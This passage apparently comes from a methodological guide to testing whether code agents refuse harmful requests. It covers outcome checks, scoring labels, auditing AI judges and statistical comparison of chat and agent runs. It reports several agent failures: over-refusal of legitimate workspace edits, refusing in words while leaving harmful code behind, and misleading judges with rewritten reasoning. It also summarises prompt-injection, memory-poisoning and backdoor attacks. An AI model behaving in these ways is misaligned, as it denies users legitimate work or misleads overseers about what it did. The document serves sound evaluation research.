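The results also can't show whether any program caused damage, because GPT-4.1 judged each run from the reply, the code and its output, and the benchmark didn't measure the load on the companies' servers. To avoid real harm, Chua kept the requests within the usual limits of these interpreters, such as one to two gigabytes of memory. A completed task may therefore have used only what the company already allowed, and a timeout may just mean that a limit worked. Google's documented limit is 30 seconds, which helps explain why the Gemini models timed out so often.

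### When a sandbox already limits the damage

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) recommends that developers first put a hosted interpreter in a sandbox and treat the model's refusals as an extra layer of protection. Refusals can slow an attacker down and alert security staff to an attack in progress.

An agent has good reason to refuse to break out of a sandbox or use it to attack other machines. Sandboxes can have flaws, and a user with an honest reason for such a request can usually arrange a test with the company that runs the interpreter.

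The case for refusing the requests in CIRCLE is weaker. A developer may need to know how much memory a million records take up. If the sandbox stops the program at its limit, refusing does little to protect the company and leaves the developer without an answer. The agent could run a smaller version and explain why, but Chua's judge may label that incorrect code because it simplifies the task.

The difference between 7.1% and 0.5% therefore doesn't show that o4-mini is safer than GPT-4.1. The same requests would be a better test of caution on a computer without such limits, where a resource-heavy program could freeze other people's work. Before choosing the requests, a tester should list what the sandbox already prevents and decide which of the remaining actions the agent ought to refuse.

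### Harm without a malicious user

Two benchmarks from 2026 check what agents do to a machine, but most of their cases don't test whether an agent refuses a malicious user. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic project workspaces, all with an honest user. The best model completed only 31.0% of the tasks safely, and every model had a harmful violation rate above 54%. Ba and colleagues tested six models in two harnesses, and only one of their four attacks comes directly from a malicious user.

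| Benchmark | Type of case | Source of the harm | Tests refusal of a malicious user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | Embedded injection | Hostile instructions in project files or tool output | No |
| SABER | Risky self-selection | The agent's choice of a dangerous method | No |
| SABER | Contextual warnings | A warning in the project that the agent misses or ignores | No |
| CIBER | Direct prompt injection | The user's request | Yes |
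| CIBER | Indirect prompt injection | Altered tool output | No |
| CIBER | Memory poisoning | A forged conversation history | No |
| CIBER | Prompt-based backdoor | An altered system prompt | No |

Memory poisoning is the least clear case, because the final request is also malicious but follows a forged history in which the agent carried out an earlier harmful request and received praise for it. If the agent complies, the tester can't tell whether it would have refused the same request without that history.

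SABER's results show that refusal is a poor predictor of an agent's other behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had unsafe rates of at most 1.1% on HarmBench and AgentHarm, two collections of harmful requests, but both were among the 13 models that caused harmful violations in more than half of SABER's tasks.

Ba and colleagues report an attack success rate of 62.5% for requests that describe the code in words, 55.6% for plain instructions and 48.4% for the code itself. This resembles RedCode's finding that agents carry out step-by-step descriptions more often than code. But the rates appear to combine all four attacks, and forged histories and altered tool output worked much better than direct requests. Only the separate results for direct prompt injection are evidence about refusal.

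### Building an outcome check

A tester can build a better check by combining the methods of these benchmarks. Every run should start in a new container, because a file that one agent deletes would otherwise be missing for the next. The container should hold only dummy data, such as invented customer records and passwords, and have no connection to the outside network. If a task involves sending data, the tester can set up a dummy server inside the closed network and record everything that arrives.

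Before the agent starts, the tester records the state of the container, including a list of files with their permissions, the running programs, the user accounts and a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do. After the run, the tester records the state again and compares the two records. The tester should make both records with separate commands rather than ask the agent for them, and should store them where the agent can't change them.

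Some harmful actions leave no trace in the final state, such as reading a secret file, or deleting a file and later restoring it. To detect reads, the tester can put a unique phrase in each secret file and search for it in the agent's output and the dummy server's records. A log of every tool call will show deletions that the agent reversed. For tests like CIRCLE, the tester also needs to measure processor and memory use during the run, since both may return to normal once the program stops.

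The check itself needs testing. Guo and colleagues ran each risky program without an agent to confirm that it worked and that their script detected the result. Without this step, a broken program could make every agent look safe. The tester should also run a few harmless tasks to make sure the check doesn't report them as harmful.

Finally, the tester has to look for failed attempts. RedCode puts these under "execution failure", together with runs in which the agent only explained the code, while CIBER labels attempts separately. The tester can identify failed attempts by comparing the log of tool calls with the change in the container.

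Suppose an agent receives 100 requests to delete a colleague's backups out of spite. It deletes them in 45 runs, tries but lacks permission in 15, and never tries in the other 40. The attack success rate is 45%, but the refusal rate is at most 40%, not 55%, because the agent attempted the deletion in 60 runs. The refusal rate could be even lower, because in some of the other 40 runs the agent may have misunderstood the request or been unable to find the backups.

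## Scoring the whole run

In the backup example, a tester who checked only whether the backups were gone would have counted 15 failed attempts as refusals. The same mistake is easy to make with an agent that writes malware. The agent may ask a question, produce something milder than the user wanted, or write a program that doesn't work. Neither "refused" nor "complied" describes any of these outcomes well.

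*SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, has four labels instead of two. Human annotators applied them to two models' runs on 150 harmful tasks:

| Model | Refused at once | Started, then refused | Tried and failed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.8% | 45.1% | 29.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 77.1% | 22.2% |

Qwen2-VL-72B refused fewer than 1% of the tasks but completed only 22%, because it failed at the rest. A tester who scored only completion could mistake those failures for caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19% of the tasks immediately and 64% by the end of the run, so a tester who looked only at its first response would have missed most of its refusals.

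### Seven outcomes for a code agent

Scoring a code agent requires more labels than scoring a web agent, because a code agent can discover the harm in a project's files and leave harmful files behind.

| Outcome | Evidence in the log | Evidence in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Declines before acting | A refusal and no tool calls | No change |
| Declines after reading the files | Calls that only read or search, then a refusal | No change |
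| Declines in words but leaves harmful code | A refusal, and a call that writes harmful code | Harmful code |
| Asks a question | A request for details or permission, then a stop | No harmful code |
| Delivers a harmless substitute | A switch to a demonstration or a defensive tool | Code without the harmful function |
| Tries and fails | Calls aimed at the harmful task, often with errors | Missing, unfinished or irrelevant code |
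| Delivers harmful code | Calls that write the harmful function | The harmful function, whether or not it runs |

Refusals after reading deserve their own label because they show whether the agent used what it found. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to attack websites, and used one judge for refusal and another for whether the agent had inspected the target before deciding. On realistic sites, only 18 of 800 runs contained both an inspection and a refusal. GPT-5.2 refused in 62% of its runs, but had inspected the target first in only 13 of those refusals. Its refusal rate alone would have greatly overstated its ability to recognise a real target.

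A run can be labelled a refusal even when the agent was wrong to refuse. According to *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of harmless research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them. The researchers could recognise these runs because the log contained certain phrases and the main program had not been edited. Either sign alone would be weaker evidence, since an agent can voice suspicion and still continue the task, or make no edits because it is stuck.

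Studies disagree about how to score agents that ask questions or do nothing. The JAWS-Bench judge counts an empty workspace as a refusal, while Gupta and colleagues count an empty reply as a non-refusal. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) prints judge instructions for SafeArena's four labels. Under these instructions, a refusal must give ethical, legal or moral grounds, and a failed attempt must include at least one action. An agent that asks which operating system the user has, and then stops, fits neither label. *AURA-Eval* (2026) handles this better because it separates clarifying questions, warnings, refusals and safer alternatives from doing what the user asked.

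An agent that asks for proof of permission may be about to refuse, while one that asks which machine to attack is helping. A tester can record both responses as questions but should note which kind of question the agent asked.

Harmless substitutes are the most disputed outcome. *SkillShield* (2026), which develops safety instructions for coding agents, argues that an agent should refuse a harmful request entirely. If the agent only swaps a malicious address for a harmless one, the user can make the program harmful by putting the original address back. This is a good objection to some substitutes, but it doesn't apply when a user asks for spyware and gets a program that detects it. A workable rule is to count a substitute as harmful code if changing an address or deleting a safety check would restore the harm, and as harmless if the user would still have to write the harmful function.

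Failed attempts also come in two kinds. *AgentAuditor* (2025) tells its human labellers to mark a run unsafe if the agent clearly intended harm and only outside limits stopped it, but safe if the agent merely said it couldn't do the task. That distinction helps in judging danger, but in a refusal test neither run counts as a refusal, unless the agent said it couldn't do the task as a polite way of declining.

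Some runs will fit no label, and the tester should report how many. *AgentS4D* (2026) marks 128 of 6,560 agent runs "inconclusive", and 117 of those had not completed the original task. The unsafe rate is 68.0% with the inconclusive runs in the total and 69.4% without them, so they make little difference there. They would make much more difference in a test where a tenth of the runs crashed.

### The final message and the final files

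A tester who reads only the agent's closing message will miss harmful actions that contradict it. Cartagena and Teixeira found this mismatch between words and actions, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also reports it in smaller, openly available models given plain harmful requests.

Separate totals for verbal refusals and harmful code can't show how often an agent refuses but leaves harmful code anyway. Suppose an agent refuses in words in 40 of 100 runs and leaves harmful code in 50. It might have left harmful code in all 40 of the runs where it refused, or in none of them. The tester therefore has to record both facts for each run and count the runs where they occur together. A count of zero doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe, because an agent that never refuses would also score zero.

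Reading only the final files causes different errors. If an agent writes a working virus, then deletes the file and declines, the workspace looks the same as if it had declined at once. An empty folder may also mean that the agent asked a question or crashed. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of agents that operate a computer, which usually score only the final state and not how the agent reached it.

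The JAWS-Bench judge has this weakness. It receives the request and the final workspace, including file names, file contents and a short summary, but no log of the run, so it scored many of GPT-4.1's unanswered questions as refusals.

An agent that rarely uses its tools can also look safer than it is. Command R 7B, one of five models that Gupta and colleagues tested on tasks outside programming, made an unsafe tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, but those were the only harmful requests for which it called a tool. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so much of its apparent safety came from inactivity.

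### The four stages of JAWS-Bench

Saha and colleagues check each output in four stages to show how far a harmful request got. S is the full set of requests, C the set where the agent complied, H the set where the output was harmful, P the set where the code parsed without syntax errors, and R the set where the program ran to the end without an error. The sign ∩ denotes the requests that belong to both sets, and vertical bars denote the number of requests in a set.

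- Compliance rate = |C| / |S|
- Attack success rate (ASR) = |C ∩ H| / |S|
- Syntax-error-free rate = |C ∩ H ∩ P| / |S|
- Runtime-error-free rate = |C ∩ H ∩ P ∩ R| / |S|

Each stage counts only what passed the previous one. A harmless demonstration that runs perfectly doesn't count as working harmful code, because it failed the second stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges the first two stages. At the third, standard parsing tools check every file the agent produced. At the fourth, another agent tries to run the program in a container. It can read and execute the files but is instructed not to change them.

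GPT-4.1's results in the many-file workspace show how the stages work. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of projects:

| Stage | Projects | Share of all 180 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 174 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Harmful | 163 | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| Parsed | 144 | 80.0% | 88.3% |
| Ran | 79 | 43.9% | 54.9% |

Projects most often dropped out because they parsed but didn't run, which happened 65 times. The judge recorded at most six refusals.

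The 79 working projects amount to 44% of all requests, 48% of the harmful outputs and 55% of the harmful outputs that parsed. These percentages measure different things. The 44% estimates how often a user who makes such a request gets working harmful code, while the 48% estimates how often a harmful output works.

Reporting only the share of harmful outputs that ran can hide a large difference between two agents. Llama-3.1-70B produced harmful output for 81 of the 180 projects, and 36 of those outputs ran. That is 20% of all requests, less than half of GPT-4.1's rate. But it is 44% of harmful outputs, close to GPT-4.1's 48%, so the two agents look about equally dangerous by that measure.

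The Llama-3.1-70B agent complied on 153 projects, but 72 of these passed the first stage and then failed the second. The judge's rules should rarely produce this result, because they count a leftover gap marker as a refusal and a completed gap as harmful. Either the 72 projects contain garbled or irrelevant code, or the judge applied its rule about the marker inconsistently. Either way, the difference between 85% compliance and 45% ASR isn't a sign that the agent held back.

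### What an exit code can't show

At the last stage, Saha and colleagues require a program to finish with exit code 0. An exit code is a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, and by convention zero means no error. A program can return zero without doing what the user wanted. For example, a program that is supposed to encrypt files might find none, print a message and end with code 0. The worm described earlier, whose function for spreading only prints text, could pass too.

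The rule can also count working malware as a failure. A keylogger or a backdoor is meant to keep running until somebody stops it, so it may never return an exit code. The restricted network can break working malware too. The judge's instructions make it hard to know how often this happened. The judge has to decide whether the code runs without errors, but the instructions don't cover exit codes or programs that keep running. The judge is also told to "simulate or describe" the execution as well as attempt it, so some verdicts may rest partly on the judge's expectations.

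The container may be too generous in other cases. Programs run there with full administrator rights, which malware on a victim's computer often lacks.

Even a real failure may be weak evidence of safety. A program can fail because of a missing package or a wrong file path, and a user with a code agent can paste in the error message and ask for a repair. JAWS-Bench doesn't allow this follow-up. Some of GPT-4.1's 65 projects that parsed but didn't run may have needed only one edit to work. The third stage is also strict, since a syntax error in any file fails the whole project.

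A better final stage would check for the harm itself, using the kind of environment check described in the previous section. For a program meant to encrypt files, the tester would put dummy files in the container and see whether they were still readable afterwards. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that cause harm by accident. Each of its 150 harmless coding tasks has one fixed test for whether the agent finished the job and another for a particular kind of damage, such as emptying a file the user never asked it to change. On average, the agents finished 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. Fixed tests give the same verdict every time, whereas a language model's verdict can change with its version or instructions. However, each test detects only the damage its designers anticipated.

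### Working code and refusal

The share of requests that end in working code measures severity, or how bad the result is when the agent doesn't refuse. This rate depends heavily on programming skill. If a developer improved GPT-4.1's programming without changing its safety training, more of the 65 failed projects would run and the rate would rise, even though the model would refuse as often as before. A model can also have a low rate because it programs poorly, and the one-file workspace results showed that a low rate may have little to do with refusal.

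Severity is still worth reporting, as long as it has its own column. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) keeps the two apart by reporting a refusal rate alongside a Harm Progression Score, which is the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out:

Harm Progression Score = harmful steps carried out / harmful steps in the plan

If a task has four harmful steps and the agent completes three before an error stops it, the score is 0.75. Exit codes would give this run the same result as one in which the agent never started. The score weights all harmful steps equally, even though the last step of an attack may do nearly all the damage.

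### How well judges agree with people

All these labels depend on the judge. To check its accuracy, Saha and colleagues sampled 100 outputs from the three workspaces, and several authors labelled them independently. They report three disagreements with the judge, all in the empty workspace and all involving the label "unclear". They also checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on whether a program ran, and all were correct.

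These are good results, but the check was small. A judge that was wrong 6% of the time would still get 50 out of 50 about once in 20 tries. The paper gives no kappa or other agreement statistic, among the authors or between them and the judge. It also doesn't report whether the authors saw the judge's verdicts before choosing their own labels.

The main problem is that the labels describe outputs rather than whole runs, and a larger check would not have solved it. If a person and a judge both count an empty folder as a refusal, they will agree perfectly, but neither will notice that the agent had asked a question.

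*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MalwareBench, found more disagreement even in chat. Three experts labelled 300 replies for refusal and, where the model had answered, rated the quality from 1 to 4. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 80.33% of the replies when its quality score only had to fall in the same half of the scale as theirs, and on 67.67% when it had to match exactly. The paper also reports 89.67% "consistency", which appears to cover only the refusal label, because the two reported error rates add up to exactly the remaining 10.33%. If so, GPT-4o got the refusal label wrong for 31 of the 300 replies.

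The choice of judge changed the refusal rates by far more than the gap between many models. Across the 29 models and the requests with jailbreak methods, the average refusal rate was 45.1% with GPT-4o as judge, 63.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 40.7% with Llama-3.3-70B. (The mean of the three is 49.7%, although the abstract gives 39.9%.) The effect was largest for weak models. CodeGen-Multi, a small model that often gave irrelevant answers, had a refusal rate of 43% with GPT-4o as judge and 81% with GPT-4o-mini, apparently because GPT-4o-mini counted many of the irrelevant answers as refusals.

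The expert labels allow a rough correction. In the sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o overcounted refusals by about 4 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini by about 23, while Llama-3.3-70B undercounted them by 7. Adjusting for these errors puts the GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini estimates at about 41% and 40%, which removes most of their disagreement. But it moves the Llama-3.3-70B estimate to about 48%, away from the other two. The 300 replies may not have been typical of the rest, and the remaining difference suggests that none of the corrected rates is reliable to within a few points.

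### Judges that read agent runs

Runs are longer than chat replies and give judges more to misread. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that judges do well when the answer is in one place and less well when they have to follow the whole run.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models' labels with the majority label of three human annotators on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about whether an agent had read certain files, damaged its environment or used up its resources. They had trouble judging whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log. Several of the seven outcomes require the same tracking, especially a refusal that comes after harmful work.

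Detailed criteria seem to help. For *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made 941 decisions about agent runs on 50 tasks and agreed with human judgements on 96% of them, with a kappa of about 0.90. GPT-5.5 judged the runs twice, and its two sets of answers differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human set. That leaves little room to improve agreement without a more consistent judge. All the runs came from one model, Opus 4.8, so another agent's logs might be harder to judge.

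SafeArena reports a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-4o and human annotators, but only for runs on which two annotators had already agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Excluding those cases probably made little difference in SafeArena because the annotators rarely disagreed (their own kappa was 0.96), but it could inflate the kappa considerably in a test with more ambiguous runs.

An agent's own explanations can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs on websites and left every action and result unchanged. This raised the rate at which judges wrongly credited the agent with success by up to 90%. Warning the judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. The study did not test code agents' reasoning about malware, but an agent that calls its program an educational demonstration may persuade a judge that it delivered a harmless substitute. The judge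 should have to cite the line of code or the tool result that supports its label.

### How to audit a judge

An audit compares the judge's labels with labels from people who don't know what the judge decided. In a good example, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) drew 100 runs evenly from five agent configurations and had three experts label all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts had the same information as the judge, so any disagreement came from how they applied the criteria. *DailySafe* (2026), which tests everyday conversations, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched 269 of 300 manual safety labels, but its audit included a second look at the disagreements. Reviewers who know where their labels differ from the judge's may change them to match.

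For a code agent, the tester should add a second round in which people see the full log and the files. If the judge agrees with people given the same material it had but not with people given the full log, it is applying its rules correctly but needs more information. That comparison would have exposed the problem with GPT-4.1's questions.

A random sample may contain too few of the rarer outcomes. If an agent refuses 3% of requests, 200 random runs will include only about six refusals. The tester can add runs that probably contain refusals, but must then weight them so they don't count for more than their real share.

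Testers can also get enough examples by planting errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a correct run in a known way, such as by removing a step, and checks whether the judge notices. It warns that judges may prefer longer runs and may overlook a tool call with wrong arguments. For a refusal test, the tester could insert one call that saves a harmful file into a run that ends in a clean refusal. If the judge still answers "declined before acting", it isn't reading the tool calls.

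The audit should produce two numbers for each label. For the label "harmful code", sensitivity is the share of truly harmful runs that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of other runs that it correctly leaves unlabelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using both to correct the judge's rate. The standard formula is:

Corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

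Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags harmful code in 50% of an agent's runs. The corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. Its confidence interval has to account for sampling error in both the audit and the test, so a small audit gives a wide interval.

These numbers can differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one audit to correct the scores of several models without checking that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. If the same judge had a specificity of 95% on a second agent, perhaps because that agent rarely writes ambiguous demonstrations, an observed rate of 50% would be corrected to 53%, ten points higher than the first agent's corrected rate from the same raw score.

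Young and Moody recommend a panel of judges from different developers, which reduces the risk that one model's biases determine the result but doesn't replace the human labels. Gupta and colleagues checked their refusal judge, Claude Opus 5, only against Claude Fable 5, and the two agreed on 97.4% of 538 examples. Both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, so the agreement shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

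## Running a fair comparison, with harmless controls

Once the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, they run the same model in chat and as an agent and measure the difference. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, and several things can change without the tester noticing.

### What to keep the same

The tester should request an exact model version and log which model answers every call, because a different model may answer. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 answered at least one call in 27.6% of the runs assigned to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's service makes this switch when a safety classifier flags a request, so in a refusal test it would happen most often on the requests most important to the result.

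The chat and agent conditions need the same requests, word for word, and the same sampling settings, including temperature (how much a model's answers vary), amount of reasoning and maximum reply length. A chat reply that hits its length limit halfway through a program will look less harmful than an agent's finished file.

The judge should also see the chat and agent results in the same form. The tester can save any code from the chat reply in an empty folder and give the judge that folder with the conversation, as for an agent's run. Alternating chat and agent runs over the same few days also helps, because companies can change their services from week to week.

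### Changing one thing at a time

A chat model and a full agent differ in at least five ways. To find out which of them matters, the tester can add them one by one:

| Condition | What the tester adds | What the comparison with the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The request alone | (starting point) |
| Instructions | The harness's system prompt, without the list of tools | The role and rules that the harness gives the model |
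| Files | The text of the workspace files, pasted into the message | Seeing the code |
| Turns | The harness's automatic messages after each reply | Being asked again |
| Tools | Tools that read and write files, instead of the pasted text | Being able to act |
| Execution | Permission to run code and read the errors | Testing and repairing the program |

The tester can skip the "files" condition if the workspace is empty. If the workspace contains files, adding the tools also changes what the model sees, because it now has to open the files itself. If the model refuses less often once it has the tools, the tester should check the log to see which files it opened.

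Letting agents run code will probably affect the rate of working code more than the refusal rate, since most agents have agreed to help before they run anything.

The size of each effect can depend on the order in which components are added. An automatic message to continue might do little in chat but much more once the model has tools. The tester can check this by starting from the full agent and removing one component at a time. With 200 requests, the six conditions in the table take 1,200 runs per model, so a tester with a small budget could run just plain chat and the full agent first. Even if those two give the same result, the steps between them may have opposite effects that cancel out.

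*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) varied only whether the agent kept its earlier conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra, running in Codex, worked through 50 security problems in three stages: explain a flaw, demonstrate it and exploit it. The agent refused 44 of the 150 stages when it began each one with an empty context, and 41 when it kept the conversation from earlier stages. Keeping the conversation therefore hardly affected refusal, but it cut the average exploit stage from 15.2 turns to 5.3. The experiment covered one model with one run per stage, but it shows that a change can make an agent more efficient without much affecting its willingness.

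### Questions, automatic messages, time limits and crashes

Some runs will end in neither a refusal nor a program. The tester should decide how to handle these runs before seeing any results, and apply the same rules to the chat tests.

An agent that asks a question may stop if it gets no answer, as GPT-4.1 did in JAWS-Bench. The tester can prepare one standard reply that lets the agent choose the technical details but gives it no new reason to help. If the agent asks for proof of permission, the reply should say that the user has nothing to add. The tester should use the same reply in chat and count how often they had to send it in each condition.

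When a model refused, OpenHands automatically told it to continue, whereas *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) stopped its agents at the first refusal its software detected. It is best to run both versions and record the first refusal as well as the final outcome.

Some products also retry on their own. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's safeguards flagged 43 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and Codex reconnected and tried again. The agent finished 25 of those runs, and 23 of the 25 passed. The researchers counted these retries as part of the run, which is reasonable because a Codex user would get them too.

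**Time limits.** A run that reaches its time limit shouldn't be counted as a refusal. Davidovich and colleagues scored whatever the agent had left behind when time ran out, so an unfinished run could still pass. A refusal test can score these runs the same way and also label them "timed out". If many runs time out, the tester should raise the limit, because an agent might have refused or finished the malware with more time.

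**Crashes.** If the harness, the network or the model's provider failed, Davidovich and colleagues logged the attempt, excluded it and ran it again. They never reran an attempt that already had a score. Kassianik and colleagues instead kept six provider errors among MiniMax M3's 117 attempts and counted them as failures. Their method measures how well the service works for a customer, but in a refusal test it would make an unreliable service look safe. If 10 of 200 runs crash and count as harmless, the attack success rate (ASR) could be up to five percentage points too low. Agents make many more calls than chat models and so have more chances to crash, so counting crashes as harmless could make agents look safer by comparison.

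Rerunning crashed attempts avoids that bias, but a safeguard that blocks a request can look like a technical error. A script that reruns every error until it gets an answer would erase those blocks from the results.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a model, once in chat and once as an agent. (These numbers are invented.) The model complies with 40 requests in chat and 60 as an agent. Matching the results request by request gives four groups:

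| | Agent complied | Agent did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat complied | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Chat did not comply | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The 160 requests with the same result in both conditions don't contribute to the difference. It comes entirely from the 30 requests that the model complied with only as an agent (b) and the 10 that it complied with only in chat (c). With n = 200 requests:

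- Difference = (b − c) / n = 20 / 200 = 10 percentage points
- Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √38 / 200 ≈ 3.1 points
- 95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 3.1, or about 4 to 16 points

McNemar's test checks whether a difference this large could easily be chance. If running the model as an agent made no difference, the 40 requests with different results should split about evenly, with 20 on each side. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

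McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 400 / 40 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and a value of 10 or more in fewer than 1 in 500. The tester can be fairly confident that this model complies more often as an agent, though the true difference could be as small as 4 points.

A tester who had only the totals would have to treat the two sets of results as unrelated, which would widen the interval to about 2 to 18 points. The same totals could also produce very different values of McNemar's statistic. It would be 20 if the agent had complied with all 40 of the requests that the chat model accepted, plus 20 more, but only 4 if the agent's 60 requests and the chat model's 40 had none in common. The chat and agent rates that Saha and colleagues report have this limitation, since the published percentages don't show which requests had different outcomes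 in the two settings.

As in the comparison of workspaces, the tester should also read the runs for the 40 requests with different results.

### Variants of one request

These calculations assume that the 200 requests are independent. They aren't if the tester wrote 20 requests and reworded each one ten times. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others, so the tenth version adds much less information than a new request would.

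A standard formula estimates how much information is lost:

Effective number of requests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and r is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For a comparison between chat and agent, r measures how similarly the versions change between the two conditions. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones. The interval in the example would run from about −4 to 24 points, and the tester could no longer rule out that the agent makes no difference.

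Results can cluster strongly on a few tasks. In Davidovich and colleagues' experiments, safeguards intervened in 98 runs, all on 16 of the 89 tasks, and four tasks accounted for 48 of those runs. The researchers might have learned little about what triggers the safeguards by repeating the other 73 tasks many more times.

Bootstrapping by task takes this into account. The tester draws tasks at random from the test set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all versions and repetitions of a task together. The tester repeats this several thousand times, recalculating the difference each time, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

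Kassianik and colleagues resampled tasks this way to measure how a larger budget affected performance on hacking exercises. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate rose by 18.8 percentage points, with an interval from 10.3 to 29.1. The interval is wide because the 117 attempts covered only 39 different exercises.

### Repeated attempts

A single attempt per request also underestimates what a persistent user could get. If an agent complies 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in five attempts is:

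1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 1 − 0.33 = 67%

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. An average of 20% could mean that the agent always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. Five attempts per request would then succeed on 20% of requests, the same as one attempt. If the agent instead complies 40% of the time with half of the requests and never with the rest, five attempts would succeed on 46%.

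A safeguard may trigger on only some attempts at a task or on all of them. Davidovich and colleagues found that OpenAI's safeguards stopped some attempts at a task and let identical ones through. But one task, about recovering a secret from a vulnerable program, triggered a safeguard on every attempt by two of the agents.

A real attacker's attempts also affect one another. The attacker can reword a request after a refusal or reuse files from an earlier attempt, which makes success more likely, but the provider might notice the pattern and close the account. The tester therefore has to measure the success rate over five attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate, and should report whether each attempt began in a new workspace.

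The chat model and the agent need the same number of attempts, or the one with fewer will look safer. Repeating the chat condition also shows how much results vary by chance. If 15 of the 200 requests switch between refusal and compliance across two identical chat runs, some of the 40 changes between chat and agent are probably random too.

### Harmless tasks of equal difficulty

To tell whether a low ASR comes from refusal or from poor programming, the tester can pair every harmful request with a harmless one that needs the same skills. For example, a request for a program that secretly copies someone's documents to a server could be paired with a request for an ordinary backup program. Both tasks should use the same programming language and tools and require about the same amount of code.

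Suppose two agents each have an ASR of 20%. One completes 90% of the harmless tasks and the other 25%. The first agent could probably have written much more malware than it did, so its low ASR is good evidence of refusal. The second agent's low ASR may mostly reflect poor programming.

The harness alone can cause a difference this large. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in two harnesses without security restrictions, and it completed 71.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. Grok 4.5 completed slightly more in Grok Build (82.0%) than in Codex (76.8%). A tester who moved Luna from Codex to Grok Build might see its ASR fall by half and conclude that the new harness was safer.

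The harmless tasks also have to be possible in the test environment. Refusal tests usually restrict the network, so any agent will fail a task that needs to download something. Davidovich and colleagues checked their tasks by running the official solutions under their strictest security policy. The solutions worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. The researchers wrote new solutions for 32 and concluded that the other seven were impossible.

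A model may have seen public harmless tasks in training, just as it may have seen public refusal corpora. One of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks required the agent to download a dataset and count its tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In one run, the download failed, but the agent submitted the exact number anyway and passed. Kassianik and colleagues tested for prior exposure by giving models questions from a public security exercise without any of the data or tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points. New harmless tasks therefore measure ability better than well-known ones.

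### Legitimate tasks that look harmful

Ordinary programming tasks can't show whether an agent refuses too much, because few of them look suspicious. This requires legitimate security work that resembles the harmful requests. Bhatt and colleagues introduced such a control in CYBERSECEVAL 2, along with a measure called the false refusal rate:

False refusal rate = harmless requests refused as unsafe / all harmless requests

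Their harmless requests were "borderline", meaning that they concerned cybersecurity and might look malicious, but a defender could reasonably make them. Several of the models they tested in 2024 refused fewer than 15% of these requests, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. These were chat models, so the results don't show how often an agent would stop in the middle of legitimate work.

The definition has varied since then. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model to reason about security and used a judge to detect excessive refusal. The judge could label an answer as a refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate, and the researchers counted everything except "appropriate" as excessive refusal. A model that misunderstood a question would therefore score worse even if it had tried to help.

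Studies from 2026 give very different rates, depending on how closely the legitimate work resembles an attack:

| Study | Legitimate work | Share refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillShield* | 731 ordinary programming tasks, with added security instructions | At most 0.68% in 32 of 36 configurations |
| Davidovich and colleagues | 89 command-line tasks, a few of them about security | 0.9% of runs without security restrictions |
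| Kassianik and colleagues | 31 questions about past attacks on a company | 0% to 5.4%, depending on the model |
| Saebo and colleagues | 587 lower-risk requests about software flaws | 28% to 62% for five of ten models |
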